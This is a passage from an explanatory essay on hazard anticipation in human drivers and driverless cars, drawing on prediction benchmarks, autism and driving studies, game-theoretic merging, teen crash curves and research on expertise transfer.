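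In *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (2024), Engström and colleagues at Waymo turned this into a framework for reaction times. Crash investigators traditionally allow a driver a fixed time, often around 1.5 seconds, to respond to a stimulus. But in real traffic it's often unclear what the stimulus was. For example, when a car drifts slowly out of a side road, the danger doesn't begin at a single instant. The framework therefore starts from what the driver believed beforehand and treats the response as a change of belief caused by surprising evidence.

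A simple version of the idea uses Bayes' rule for odds:

odds of a conflict now = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Each *r* is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the latest glimpse is if a conflict is developing than if it isn't. The driver brakes when the odds reach a threshold.

Suppose a pedestrian on the pavement begins to turn towards the kerb, and each tenth of a second of her movement is three times as likely if she is about to step out. On an ordinary street the driver gives this a 1% chance at first, which is odds of 1 to 99, and will brake at even odds. The evidence has to multiply the odds by 99. Four glimpses give 81, which isn't quite enough, so the driver decides after five, or half a second. Outside a school the same driver might start at 20%, or 1 to 4, and two glimpses are enough. The driver saves 0.3 seconds, which at 30 mph is four metres of road.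 (The numbers are made up, and successive glimpses of a real pedestrian are not independent, but slower or faster evidence would work the same way.)

In the formula, the starting odds and the likelihood ratios describe what the driver anticipates, and the braking threshold describes how much risk the driver accepts. The result of a reaction-time test depends on all of these, while the result of the prediction test depends only slightly on the threshold.

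For real crashes and near-crashes, the Waymo researchers used a cruder method. People watched recordings from cars that American volunteers had driven, and marked when the first surprising evidence appeared and by when the conflict should have been clear. Drivers took longer to respond when the gap between the two marks was longer, meaning that the evidence had built up more slowly. Such a model depends on how well the marks are placed. If the people placing them were guided by when the driver braked, the model would be circular in the way Dekker and Hollnagel complained about. Engström and colleagues propose that machine-learning models that predict traffic could eventually calculate the surprise instead.

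### How a driving system predicts

In a conventional driverless car, prediction comes between perception and planning. The perception software produces a list of tracked objects, each with a type, position, speed and heading, and a map supplies the lanes, crossings and traffic lights. A neural network uses a short history of this information to predict several possible paths for each road user, each with a probability. The better networks predict all the road users' paths jointly, since whether one car goes at a junction depends on whether another does. End-to-end networks may do all this internally without producing a separate list of paths.

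*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger et al., 2021) introduced Waymo's public benchmark for the task, which contains more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. The software gets one second of history and must predict the next eight, offering up to six possible futures.

The planner then compares the car's own options against those futures. In simplified form:

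expected cost of a plan = p₁ × c₁ + p₂ × c₂ + …

where each *p* is the probability of one future and each *c* is the cost of following the plan if that future occurs. Take a cyclist who is coming up to a parked car. Overtaking at once would save three seconds, but the car would hit the cyclist if she swung out. If the developers treat a collision as being as bad as 10,000 seconds of delay, overtaking is worth it only when the chance of her swinging out is below 3 in 10,000. (A real planner would also consider passing more slowly or leaving more room.) Safe planning can therefore depend on getting very small probabilities about right. A benchmark that scores the best of six guesses barely tests this, because the unlikely path may not be among the six, and leaving it out costs almost nothing on average.

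Hidden people are a worse problem, because a system that predicts paths only for the objects it tracks will predict none for a pedestrian its sensors haven't detected.

### The pedestrian behind the van

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 25 mph towards a parked van, and a pedestrian walks out from behind it when the car is ten metres away. If the car takes half a second to start braking and then brakes hard, it hits her at about 18 mph. At 15 mph, it would have stopped in under seven metres. Slowing down beforehand makes more difference than any improvement in predicting her path after she appears.

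Extrapolation, the simplest way to predict, assumes that everything keeps moving as it is now. It works well for people in view. Schöller and colleagues showed in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2020) that assuming constant speed and direction could predict motion more accurately than the leading neural networks of the time on standard pedestrian data. But extrapolation can't predict the movements of the pedestrian behind the van until she appears, because it needs to observe her motion first.

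A system that learns from driving logs can do better. Given enough recordings, it can learn that people emerge from behind stopped vans more often than from behind hedges, and more often still when the van has its hazard lights on outside a row of shops. Nobody can label a pedestrian while she is hidden, but she appears in the recording a second later, so developers can use what happened next as the label. The logs also show human drivers slowing down or moving over as they pass vans. A network that copies them may learn to do the same without representing a pedestrian at all, which is roughly what a stored template would do for an experienced driver.

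The remaining option is to infer an unseen cause from a clue. Suppose the vehicle is a minibus with a wheelchair ramp lowered onto the road. A person who has seen such a ramp only outside a day centre can still work out that a wheelchair user may be coming down it, may be low enough for the minibus to hide them completely, and can't jump back. If lowered ramps are rare in the driving logs, a narrow system has few examples to learn this from.

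Of these three, only the last can need knowledge from outside driving, and it doesn't always. When the car in front stops for no visible reason, something is probably crossing ahead of it. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina et al., 2022) trained a model entirely on traffic recordings to estimate what is in the hidden parts of a scene from how the visible drivers behave. Outside knowledge matters when the clue is rare on the road but familiar from elsewhere, as the ramp is.

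Engineers can also avoid the inference by assuming the worst. Several research groups have built planners that place an imaginary pedestrian or vehicle at the edge of every blind spot and choose a speed at which the car could still stop. This needs geometry and a limit on how fast people move. But a car that treats every van this way will crawl along any street with parked vehicles. Designers can soften the rule by making the imaginary pedestrian less likely in some places than others, but then they need a source for those probabilities, whether logs or general knowledge. The extra knowledge would mostly help the car tell the minibus with the ramp down from the forty other vehicles on the street, and so drive past the rest at a reasonable speed.

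Average scores are a poor measure of how well prediction works in rare scenes. Makansi and colleagues, in *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors* (2021), point out that the most critical situations are much rarer than harmless ones, which therefore dominate training. They changed the training so that the network grouped difficult cases together and could apply what it learned from some to others. Predictions for difficult cases improved on four public datasets, while overall performance stayed about the same. So some of the weakness in rare scenes came from the training method, and developers could reduce it without knowledge from outside the traffic data. However, this result concerns only road users the software could already see.

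The January 2026 collision in Santa Monica is a real case of a hidden child. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it struck the child, and that according to its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car reacted much better than a person would have. The American road-safety agency opened an investigation into, among other things, whether the car had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. That depends on anticipation, because 17 mph may already have been too fast for passing a double-parked SUV outside a school. Comparing reactions can't settle this if the human driver in the model also starts at 17 mph.

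## Theory of mind: reading other road users

What a pedestrian does next depends partly on what she has noticed. If she is looking at her phone as she walks towards the kerb, she may step in front of a car she would have waited for if she had looked up. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and attention to other people and to use these to predict their behaviour.

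Understanding a gesture can require more than noticing where someone is looking. When a driver stops and waves a pedestrian across, the wave means only that this driver will wait. A second driver approaching in the next lane should realise that the pedestrian may think the whole road is clear. A police officer's raised palm overrides a green light, but the same gesture from a man greeting a friend across the street does not. To tell these apart, a driver needs institutional knowledge of who has authority over traffic, as well as an understanding of other people's minds.

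Road users rarely signal to each other explicitly. *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, a study of video from busy streets, found that eye contact played no major role, that deliberate signalling was rare to non-existent, and that the way vehicles moved mattered more. Observers who annotated 701 encounters between road users also recorded few hand gestures, flashed headlights or uses of the horn. This should help a narrow system, because its sensors record movement best. But a gesture from an officer directing traffic matters a great deal, because it replaces the usual rules.

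In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, people who described driving videos seldom mentioned other drivers' reasons. Explanations of why another driver was slowing down, for example to look for an address, made up only 2% to 3% of their references. People may think about such reasons more often than they mention them.

### Autistic people and hazards that involve a person

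The most direct human evidence comes from research on autism, a developmental condition that affects social communication. Many psychologists have held that autistic people have difficulty with theory of mind. If they are right, and if driving depends on theory of mind, autistic people should do worse on hazards that come from people than on other hazards.

In *Brief Report*, Sheppard, Ropar and colleagues (2010) showed ten clips to 23 autistic men and 21 other men. The hazard was a visible person in half of the clips (the "social" hazards) and a car in the rest. The autistic men identified fewer of the social hazards but about as many of the others. They were also slower to respond overall.

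The same team then tracked eye movements to find out where the delay arose (Sheppard, van Loon and colleagues, 2016, *Attentional Differences in a Driving Hazard Perception Task*). They tested 18 autistic and 17 other young men, none of whom drove, on 20 clips, including one of children chasing a football into the road. This time the groups identified about the same number of hazards, with medians of 17 and 18. But the autistic men took about 0.3 seconds longer to look at the hazard when it was a person, and 0.4 seconds longer when it was a car. Once they had looked, they pressed the button as quickly as the others.

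That result points to attention more than to theory of mind. Someone who struggled to work out what a pedestrian intended should look at her in good time and then hesitate, but the autistic men looked late and then did not hesitate. Their delay was also no worse for people than for cars. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the autistic men may have known less about where hazards tend to appear. They also mention that a car pulling out could count as a social hazard because a person controls it, in which case the similar delays would not rule out a social explanation.

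*Neuropsychological predictors of driving hazard detection in autism spectrum disorder and ADHD* (Bednarz, Kana and colleagues, 2021) used physical objects as the non-social hazards, which makes for a cleaner comparison with hazards involving people. Of the 48 participants who drove a simulator, 13 were autistic, 17 had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and 18 had neither condition. Only the autistic group responded more slowly to hazards involving people than to objects. Within that group, driving performance correlated with measures of both theory of mind and executive function, the set of abilities that includes planning and switching attention. A sample of 13 people is too small to separate the two.

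*Behind the wheels with autism and ADHD* (2021), a brain-imaging study, compared 46 licensed drivers from the same three categories as they watched for hazards in a scanner. When the hazard was a person, all three groups used regions associated with social processing, and the study found no differences in activation between them. Drivers who had held a licence longer showed more activity in frontal and temporal regions in response to these hazards, whatever their diagnosis. A study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference between groups, so the result doesn't show that their brains work alike.

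Later simulator results are mixed. *Hazard perception skills* (Horemans, 2022), a master's thesis, found no difference in reaction time, speed or closeness to a collision between 12 drivers with many autistic traits and 16 with few. Horemans grouped the drivers by questionnaire, so some of the 12 may not have been autistic. *Visual attention and driving behavior of male autistic individuals* (Mamo, Alhajyaseen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 autistic and 34 other men. The autistic men crashed more often at hazards signalled by another road user's visible behaviour, which ought to depend most on reading people. But the difference came from men without a licence. Licensed men in the two groups crashed at similar rates, which suggests either that experience closes the gap or that the people with the most difficulty never get a licence.

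All of these studies use an autism diagnosis or autistic traits as a proxy for weak theory of mind, which is a poor proxy. In *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) review the evidence that autistic people lack a theory of mind and conclude that it does not support the claim. Well-known findings have failed to replicate, and tests of theory of mind correlate poorly with one another, so they may not measure a single ability.

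A 2024 simulator experiment with 25 people aged 13 to 22, about half of them autistic, measured theory of mind directly. The autistic participants scored about as well as the others on the theory-of-mind test and had a similar number of simulated crashes. When the researchers grouped participants by test score instead of diagnosis, the lowest scorers crashed more than everyone else. In one task, a fast, aggressive driver needed to merge ahead of the participant, and half of the low scorers kept going, compared with fewer than 10% of the high scorers. This experiment is the best evidence that theory of mind itself matters to driving, but the low-scoring group had only six people. The low scorers also spent less time looking at the road, and they may simply have been younger, because the researchers used raw test scores without adjusting for age.

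The Nottingham team behind the first two studies now plays down the difference. *Autism and driving*, their policy brief (Sheppard, Grasmeder Allen and colleagues, 2024), describes autistic people as a little slower to look at and respond to hazards, and calls this "a relatively minor difference". That seems fair, though a car at 30 mph travels about five metres in 0.4 seconds.

### Autistic drivers' crash records

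The deficit in the laboratory is not matched by more crashes on the road. *Comparison of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Traffic Violations, and License Suspensions* (Curry et al., 2021) linked the health records of young people in New Jersey to the state's licensing and crash databases, and followed 486 autistic and 70,990 other new drivers for up to four years. *Autistic Drivers Perform Well* (Emejuru, 2023) reports that 33.5% of the autistic drivers had a police-reported crash, compared with 38.1% of the others. After adjustment, the autistic drivers' crash rate was 0.89 times that of the others (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.05). The autistic drivers also had 44% fewer moving violations and 68% fewer licence suspensions.

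*Longitudinal Study of Adverse Driving Outcomes Among Newly Licensed Adolescents with Autism* (Curry, Metzger and colleagues, 2019) had analysed a smaller set of the same records, with 261 autistic drivers. Their crash rate was 1.14 times that of other drivers (0.92 to 1.42). Both results are compatible with no difference in crash rate and make a large one unlikely.

The kinds of crash did differ. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Young Autistic Drivers Crash Less Than Their Non-Autistic Peers* reports that, among drivers who crashed, the autistic drivers were 44% less likely to have done so because of unsafe speed. They were 77% more likely to have failed to yield to a vehicle or pedestrian, and more than three times as likely to have crashed while making a left turn or U-turn. Part of this is arithmetic, since a group with fewer speeding crashes will have a larger share of every other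 kind. But multiplying the 1.77 by the overall crash ratio of 0.89 gives about 1.6, so autistic drivers probably had more failure-to-yield crashes per driver as well. (This is only a rough calculation, because the two ratios come from different adjusted models.)

An American driver turning left has to cross oncoming traffic and judge whether the approaching driver will slow down. We would therefore expect these crashes if autistic drivers read other people less well and compensated by driving more carefully. But a left turn also requires judging a gap and watching several places at once. According to Emejuru, the researchers suggested executive skills, visual processing speed, and the coordination of sight and movement as possible causes. Ordinary inattention is a less likely cause. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Neurodevelopmental Differences and Driving* describes a study in which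 young drivers with ADHD were more often inattentive when they crashed, yet less likely to crash while making these turns.

The autistic drivers' crash record may overstate their skill for two reasons. First, the study counted crashes per driver but didn't record how far anyone drove, so autistic drivers may have crashed less because they drove less or avoided difficult routes. Second, the record leaves out the many autistic people who never become drivers. *Dimensions of Self-Reported Driving Difficulty in Autistic and Non-Autistic Adults* reports a survey in which 106 of 162 autistic respondents held a full licence, compared with 189 of 215 non-autistic respondents. Twenty-three of the autistic respondents had started learning to drive and given up, compared with 12 of the non-autistic respondents.

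None of this research tests what happens when a driver has no theory of mind. Licensed autistic drivers understand that pedestrians have plans and can fail to notice a car. At most, the crash records suggest that a driver who is somewhat worse at reading people can still be about as safe as others by speeding less and following the rules. A driverless car could also drive this way, but it may be far worse at reading people than these drivers are.

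### Planning around other people's choices

The simplest forecasting software predicts each road user's path separately, which engineers call marginal prediction. Suppose two cars meet at a gap wide enough for one, and each has a 50% chance of going first. Multiplying the separate forecasts gives a 25% chance that both go and a 25% chance that both wait, although in practice one almost always goes and the other waits. Joint prediction assigns probabilities to combinations of behaviour, so it can give nearly all the probability to the two combinations in which only one car goes.

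A joint forecast can still leave out how the car's own choices affect other drivers. According to *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025), systems that predict first and plan afterwards tend to be too cautious, because they treat the forecast as fixed. A human driver changing lanes may edge over so that the driver behind makes room. A fixed forecast doesn't include that response, so the planner gains nothing by edging over.

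Engineers can include the effect by using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) treats joining a motorway as a two-player game. The driverless car on the slip road can merge or yield, and the driver on the main road can yield or accelerate. Each combination of choices gives each player a payoff based on travel time, comfort and a penalty for conflict.

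The table below shows the seconds lost by each side in a made-up example of such a game. The first number in each cell is for the driverless car and the second is for the other driver. If both go, they have to brake hard, which counts as 40 seconds lost for each.

| | Other driver yields | Other driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges first | 0, 2 | 40, 40 |
| Car waits | 4, 3 | 3, 0 |

If the car merges and the other driver yields, neither can gain by changing only their own choice, so this combination is a Nash equilibrium. The combination in which the car waits and the other driver keeps going is also an equilibrium. The car can't determine from the table alone which of these will happen, so it also needs a forecast.

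Let *p* be the chance that the other driver yields. Merging is the better choice when

40 × (1 − *p*) < 4*p* + 3 × (1 − *p*)

which works out as *p* greater than about 90.2%. The other driver faces the same kind of problem. If *q* is the chance that the car merges, yielding is better when 2*q* + 3 × (1 − *q*) < 40*q*, or *q* greater than about 7.3%. A driver who thinks there is a 5% chance of the car merging should therefore keep going, and a driver who thinks there is a 10% chance should yield. By edging over, the car may raise the driver's estimate from 5% to 10%, and with it the chance that the driver yields.

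A small change in these numbers can also reverse the decision. If the car estimates a 90% chance that the driver will yield, it should wait. If the developers had set the penalty for hard braking at 38 seconds instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 89.7% and the car should merge. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, warns that small changes in the weights on a planner's goals can switch it from yielding to aggressive merging.

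Drivers don't all have the same payoffs, since an impatient driver cares more about lost seconds. Liu and colleagues have the car estimate the other driver's style during the merge. If the other driver speeds up when the model predicted they would yield, the software revises its estimate and recalculates the game.

Distelzweig and colleagues combine a game-theoretic model with an ordinary forecasting network. For each vehicle in turn, the planner raises the probability of the forecast paths that suit that vehicle best, given what the others are expected to do. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. If the other vehicles don't move as the game-theoretic model predicts, the planner gives more weight to the network's original forecast, which makes the car more cautious. In simulation, the planner improved on the best earlier planners by 11% in lane changes that depended heavily on other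 drivers. The researchers say few developers have adopted game-theoretic planning so far.

This method doesn't suit the pedestrian with the phone. In the table, each player knows about the other and responds to what the other does, but she doesn't know that the car is there. A planner that edges the car forward, predicting that she will give way, has modeled her wrongly even if its estimate of what she wants is exactly right.

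### Predicting behaviour and attributing beliefs

A planner that plays such a game attributes goals to other drivers, which is part of theory of mind. It assumes that they want to save time and avoid a collision. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review, describes software that goes further by calculating which combination of beliefs and desires would best explain a person's movements.

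In a test scenario from *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025), a car waits to turn left onto a main road, and a building hides traffic from the right. A driver on the main road stops for a while and doesn't seem to want to turn. The waiting car infers that the only sensible reason is a hidden vehicle blocking the driver's path, and uses the gap the driver has left to make its turn. Reasoning about the driver's motives works here, but Itkina and colleagues' model learned to make the same kind of inference from traffic recordings alone.

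Two attempts to simulate human road users reached different conclusions about how much the simulated people need to infer about each other's minds. In one, *Explaining human interactions on the road*, Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) listed five things that drivers and pedestrians do when one wants to cross in front of the other. One is short-stopping, in which a driver brakes harder than necessary and stops well back to encourage the pedestrian to go. A simulated driver that looked only half a second ahead did not short-stop, even when it could estimate the pedestrian's intentions. It did once it also considered how the whole encounter would turn out for both of them. Only a version that combined these abilities with imperfect eyesight reproduced all five behaviours. Without further adjustment, the final model also predicted fairly well who would go first in 1,280 simulated encounters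 between 32 pairs of people.

*A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) simulates drivers who never consider what the other driver wants. They forecast where the other car will probably be, based on how it is moving, and change their own plan when the risk of a collision passes a personal threshold. The simulation closely resembled 990 merges by nine pairs of people, with 29 collisions compared with the humans' 28. However, the researchers had set each driver's thresholds to match those same merges, which is a less demanding test than predicting new data. The task was also simpler because the drivers could only speed up or slow down.

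Both results could be right if merging needs less insight into other people than persuading a pedestrian to cross. But reproducing people's behaviour doesn't show how they produce it. Markkula and colleagues accept that people may rely on learned rules of thumb, with no picture of the other person's mind, though they think the rules would have to be very complex.

Attributing beliefs to other road users matters for a driverless car only if it gives different predictions from those based on posture, gaze and motion. Usually it shouldn't, because someone who hasn't noticed a car tends to show it. The predictions differ when people look the same but believe different things.

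In one hypothetical case, a driverless car is waiting at a junction with its left indicator flashing. A woman on the road straight ahead glances at it, looks down at her phone and walks towards the kerb. The passenger then changes the destination, the indicator stops flashing, and the car drives straight on towards her. In a second case, the indicator stops flashing just before she glances up. As the car approaches, her posture, gaze and motion are the same in both cases, but in the first she believes the car has turned left, so she is more likely to step out without checking again.

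Software that uses only her present appearance and movement will make the same forecast both times. Waymo's public prediction benchmark provides one second of history, which would not help if she glanced up three seconds ago. With a longer memory and enough recordings, a narrow system could learn that a pedestrian who saw an indicator before it switched off is more likely to step out.

Changing the source of her mistake would show whether a car relies on that learned pattern or has a more general ability to track beliefs. Suppose she saw a "road closed" sign, and a worker carried it away while she was reading her phone. She again believes no car is coming, but this time there was no indicator to learn from. Software that works out what she has seen, and what a closed road implies, could anticipate her mistake in both cases. A car without that ability could still slow down for everyone near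 the kerb who isn't looking at it, losing as much speed as it would by slowing down for every parked van.

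## Does general knowledge transfer to driving?

The best-known argument that drivers rely on a general understanding of the world comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), he says that a teenager with no driving experience can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while the best self-driving systems are trained on millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of simulated trials and still drive less reliably. LeCun (2024) repeated the comparison in slides for a talk at Harvard, and Finviz (2026) reports that he made it again at a summit in India, after noting that AI can already pass the bar exam.

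He explains the gap by arguing that people and animals first learn how the world works and can then pick up new tasks quickly. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of notes on his research programme, calls this understanding common sense, which it defines as the ability to use models of the world to fill in information that perception and memory don't supply. The presence of the pedestrian hidden behind a van is information of this kind.

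A common reply to LeCun's comparison is that it counts only the last 20 hours of the teenager's education, when a 17-year-old has been awake for roughly 100,000. This mostly supports LeCun, whose point is that earlier learning matters. But those hours include years of riding in cars and crossing roads, so some of the teenager's background knowledge is about traffic. People may also be better than current software at learning from a few examples, whatever they already know. The 20-hour figure doesn't separate the effects of general knowledge, knowledge of traffic and learning ability.

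Fast learning also does not show that broad knowledge is necessary. Someone with no background knowledge might reach the same standard after far more practice, and a developer can give a car far more practice than any teenager gets. LeCun seems to accept this. In an interview published as *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, he said it was "entirely possible" that fully autonomous cars would arrive without common sense.

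The figure of 20 hours is also rough. Foss, Martell and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Changes in Teenage Driver Crash Characteristics*, cite a study of North Carolina learners who drove for about 90 minutes a week, or nearly 80 hours over the year they were required to hold a learner's licence. They also cite an Australian study in which learners drove for only 50 minutes a month. The teenager's ability at the end of those hours matters more, and crash records give some idea of it.

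### After the first 20 hours

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reports that young drivers in New Jersey had 229 crashes per 10,000 drivers in their first month of driving alone. About 98% of them therefore had no recorded crash that month, which is impressive after so little practice, but the crash rate is still very high compared with that of experienced drivers.

Foss and colleagues analysed 256,975 crashes that North Carolina teenagers had in their first three years of driving alone. The monthly crash rate closely followed a power law:

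crash rate in month *x* = *a* × *x*^(−0.273)

Here *a* sets the overall height of the curve. Each doubling of the time since licensing multiplies the rate by 2^(−0.273), or about 0.83, so the rate was about 17% lower in the fourth month than in the second, and about 17% lower again in the eighth than in the fourth. Data from Nova Scotia and Victoria, Australia, gave almost the same curve. In all three places, the rate after 36 months was about 60% lower than in the first month.

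Psychologists find curves of this shape when people practise many kinds of tasks. Improvement is quick at first and then very slow. With an exponent of −0.273, halving the crash rate takes nearly 13 times as much experience, so the first halving takes about a year and the second would take until the fourteenth year, if the curve continued that far beyond the data.

General knowledge of the world can't explain the steep early part of the curve, because a 16-year-old doesn't learn much more about objects and people in six months. The crashes that declined fastest also suggest that drivers were learning something specific to the road. They included crashes while turning left or pulling out of a driveway, and crashes in which the driver failed to yield, overcorrected or ran off the road. Rear-end collisions declined more slowly. Any teenager knows that a heavy object takes time to stop, yet new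 drivers kept following too closely for years. Foss and colleagues suggest that such drivers may know they shouldn't but not yet be able to act on that knowledge.

They were surprised that drivers still had so much to learn, because everyone in the study had already driven with an adult for at least 12 months. *Learning to Drive Safely* describes the same pattern more generally, with crash rates that are low while learners are supervised, jump when they start driving alone, and then fall quickly for about six months. A parent in the passenger seat can point out a cyclist and also discourage showing off. Foss and colleagues think that much of what drivers learn once they are alone may be self-control. In *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018) followed newly qualified drivers, who reported changes in thrill-seeking and in how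 they felt about being a driver, as well as in skill.

Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver’s license* describes a study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of 90 teenagers. Unlike studies that found an early fall in crashes, it found no decline in the teenagers' rate of crashes and near-crashes over their first year of driving alone. The sample is much smaller than North Carolina's, and near-crashes may follow a different trend from crashes serious enough to be reported to the police. Still, the study is a reason for some caution about attributing the early fall entirely to learning.

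### People who start later

If general experience of life makes people safer drivers, those who start driving later should crash less at first. *Older Novice Driver Crashes in New Jersey* (Curry, Metzger and Williams, 2017) tested this with the records of just over a million new drivers. Those who got their licences at 17 had about 193 crashes a month per 10,000 drivers in their first three months. Those who started at 25 or older crashed less than half as often (a ratio of 0.48, adjusted for sex, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.50).

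Drivers who started at 17 had halved their crash rate by 19 to 24 months after licensing. People who started at 25 or older had roughly that lower crash rate from the beginning, and their rate fell by only 17% over the same period.

This apparently large benefit of being older may have little to do with knowledge, since a 17-year-old already knows most of the relevant facts about balls, children and buses. A 25-year-old has better impulse control and perhaps carries fewer friends as passengers. The researchers also had no record of how far anyone drove.

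Comparing people of the same age shows the effect of practice more clearly. Drivers who got their licences at 21 had 43% more crashes in their first year than 21-year-olds who had been driving since 18, and 87% more than those who had been driving since 17. Some of this difference is probably due to other differences between people who start early and people who start later. After four years of driving, people who started at 17 still crashed less than those who started between 18 and 20, and Curry and colleagues doubt that starting early makes people better drivers.

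Being older helps teenage drivers only a little or not at all. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that starting later reduced the early peak in crashes but had no further benefit after six months of driving. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* reports that people licensed at 18 had about 180 crashes per 1,000 drivers in their first year, compared with 130 for those licensed at 16. The 18-year-olds had two more years of ordinary life behind them, but they had spent less time as learners and may have differed in other ways, such as family income.

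### What chess masters know

The crash curve shows that drivers learn from practice, but not what they learn. Psychologists have studied the same question in chess, where skill is easier to measure. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner chess positions for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. On positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four.

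Chase and Simon then scattered the same pieces over the board at random. The master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master's advantage came from remembering familiar groups of pieces, which Chase and Simon called chunks, and not from an unusually good memory in general. If short-term memory has room for about five items, someone who remembers 20 pieces after one look must be storing them in groups of four or five. The players' timing fitted this idea, because they put down several related pieces quickly and then paused for two seconds or more before the next group.

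Chunks may also help explain how masters choose moves. Earlier research found that masters consider no more moves than weaker players but are much better at thinking of good ones. Chase and Simon argue that this is because years of practice turn slow, deliberate reasoning into fast perception.

The earlier result came from only three players, and the simple version of it needs correcting. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 28 samples from chess, music, programming, sport and other fields. Experts usually kept some advantage on random material. The correlation between expertise and memory for random material was 0.41, or about 0.29 after correction for unpublished results. Sala and Gobet argue that shuffling leaves a few familiar small groups by chance, and that experts recognize more of them.

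If driving expertise is like this, an experienced driver has a large store of road patterns, such as a bus at a stop with people crowding towards its front. Recognizing the pattern gives the driver the right expectation without any reasoning about passengers. This would fit the evidence that experienced drivers predict hidden hazards better than novices of almost the same age. It would also favor narrow systems, because the patterns come from roads and a network can train on far more road scenes than any person will see.

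But chess masters lose most of their advantage when the familiar patterns are missing. A driver with the same kind of expertise would lose much of it in a scene unlike any they had seen before, and would have to rely on common knowledge about the world, which a narrow system would lack.

### Near and far transfer

Psychologists call it near transfer when a skill carries over to a closely related task, and far transfer when the task is only loosely related. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, give driving an unfamiliar model of car as an example of near transfer. Learning Latin to get better at mathematics would be an attempt at far transfer.

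Sala and Gobet reviewed experiments that tested whether learning chess or music, or training working memory, improved children's general mental abilities or schoolwork. The overall effect was 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for memory training, but many of the experiments compared trained children with children who did nothing special. When the comparison group did some other new activity, the effect fell to 0.03 for music and 0.05 for memory training, neither distinguishable from zero. Only one chess study had such a group, and its effect was small.

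Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, report an analysis that pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses covering 21,968 people. There was near transfer, but far transfer was zero once the researchers allowed for publication bias and used only active comparison groups.

These experiments tested whether practice at a narrow task makes people better at everything else. They don't rule out transfer in the opposite direction, which is how general knowledge would help with driving. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* reviews research that comes closer to testing this, and finds no support for the claim that general perceptual or cognitive training improves performance in sport. Driving is like many sports in that people have to predict others' movements quickly, but this kind of training exercises abilities such as attention and doesn't teach facts about the world.

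Sala and Gobet favour an old theory that transfer depends on how many elements two tasks share. On that theory, some general knowledge should transfer to driving easily, because the same facts hold on the road. Children run after toys in streets as well as gardens, and water is as heavy on a flooded road as in a bucket. Speed of recognition should transfer badly, because a driver has only a second or two to connect the fact with what is visible through the windscreen. Although people get plenty of practice with children outside the car, they get little practice there at spotting them from a moving vehicle.

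### Driving in other countries

Cross-country studies test near transfer, since drivers everywhere deal with pedestrians and side roads but the rules and habits differ. In 2013, Lim, Sheppard and Crundall showed Malaysian and British drivers the same clips of roads in both countries and asked them to respond to hazards. The British drivers responded to many more hazards than the Malaysian drivers did, especially in the Malaysian clips. Experienced drivers of either nationality did no better than novices.

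The team then turned the same clips into a prediction test, reported in *A predictive hazard perception paradigm differentiates driving experience cross-culturally* (Lim, Sheppard and Crundall, 2014). In both countries, experienced drivers now did better than novices on the British clips, but not on the Malaysian ones. Experienced Malaysians therefore seem to have learned something at home that helped them predict events on British roads, though they may also have been older than the novices. Malaysian drivers predicted less accurately overall, and Lim and colleagues concluded that meeting more hazards on Malaysian roads had not made drivers better at predicting them. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that skill comes entirely from practice.

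Ventsislavova, Crundall and colleagues report in *A comparison of hazard perception and hazard prediction tests* that, when filming in Malaysia, the researchers had to throw out many hazards in which a motorcycle overtook the camera car and cut in front of it without warning. Nothing visible beforehand would have helped an experienced driver. These scenes are a little like the random chess positions, because they have no familiar structure for an expert to use.

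In a comparison of Chinese, Spanish and British drivers, everyone watched clips from all three countries, which are very different places to drive. The World Health Organization's estimates at the time were 18.8 road deaths a year per 100,000 people in China, 3.7 in Spain and 2.9 in Britain, and the British drive on the other side of the road. Hazard ratings differed by nationality but prediction scores did not, so the ability to predict what will happen seems to transfer between countries better than the threshold for calling it dangerous. However, the study had only about 50 drivers from each country, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

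Some driving habits also transfer, though not always usefully. Ventsislavova cites research in which British drivers searched a fairly narrow area on British roads, while Malaysian drivers looked more widely even where the road was simple. She thinks driving in Malaysia may have trained them to do this.

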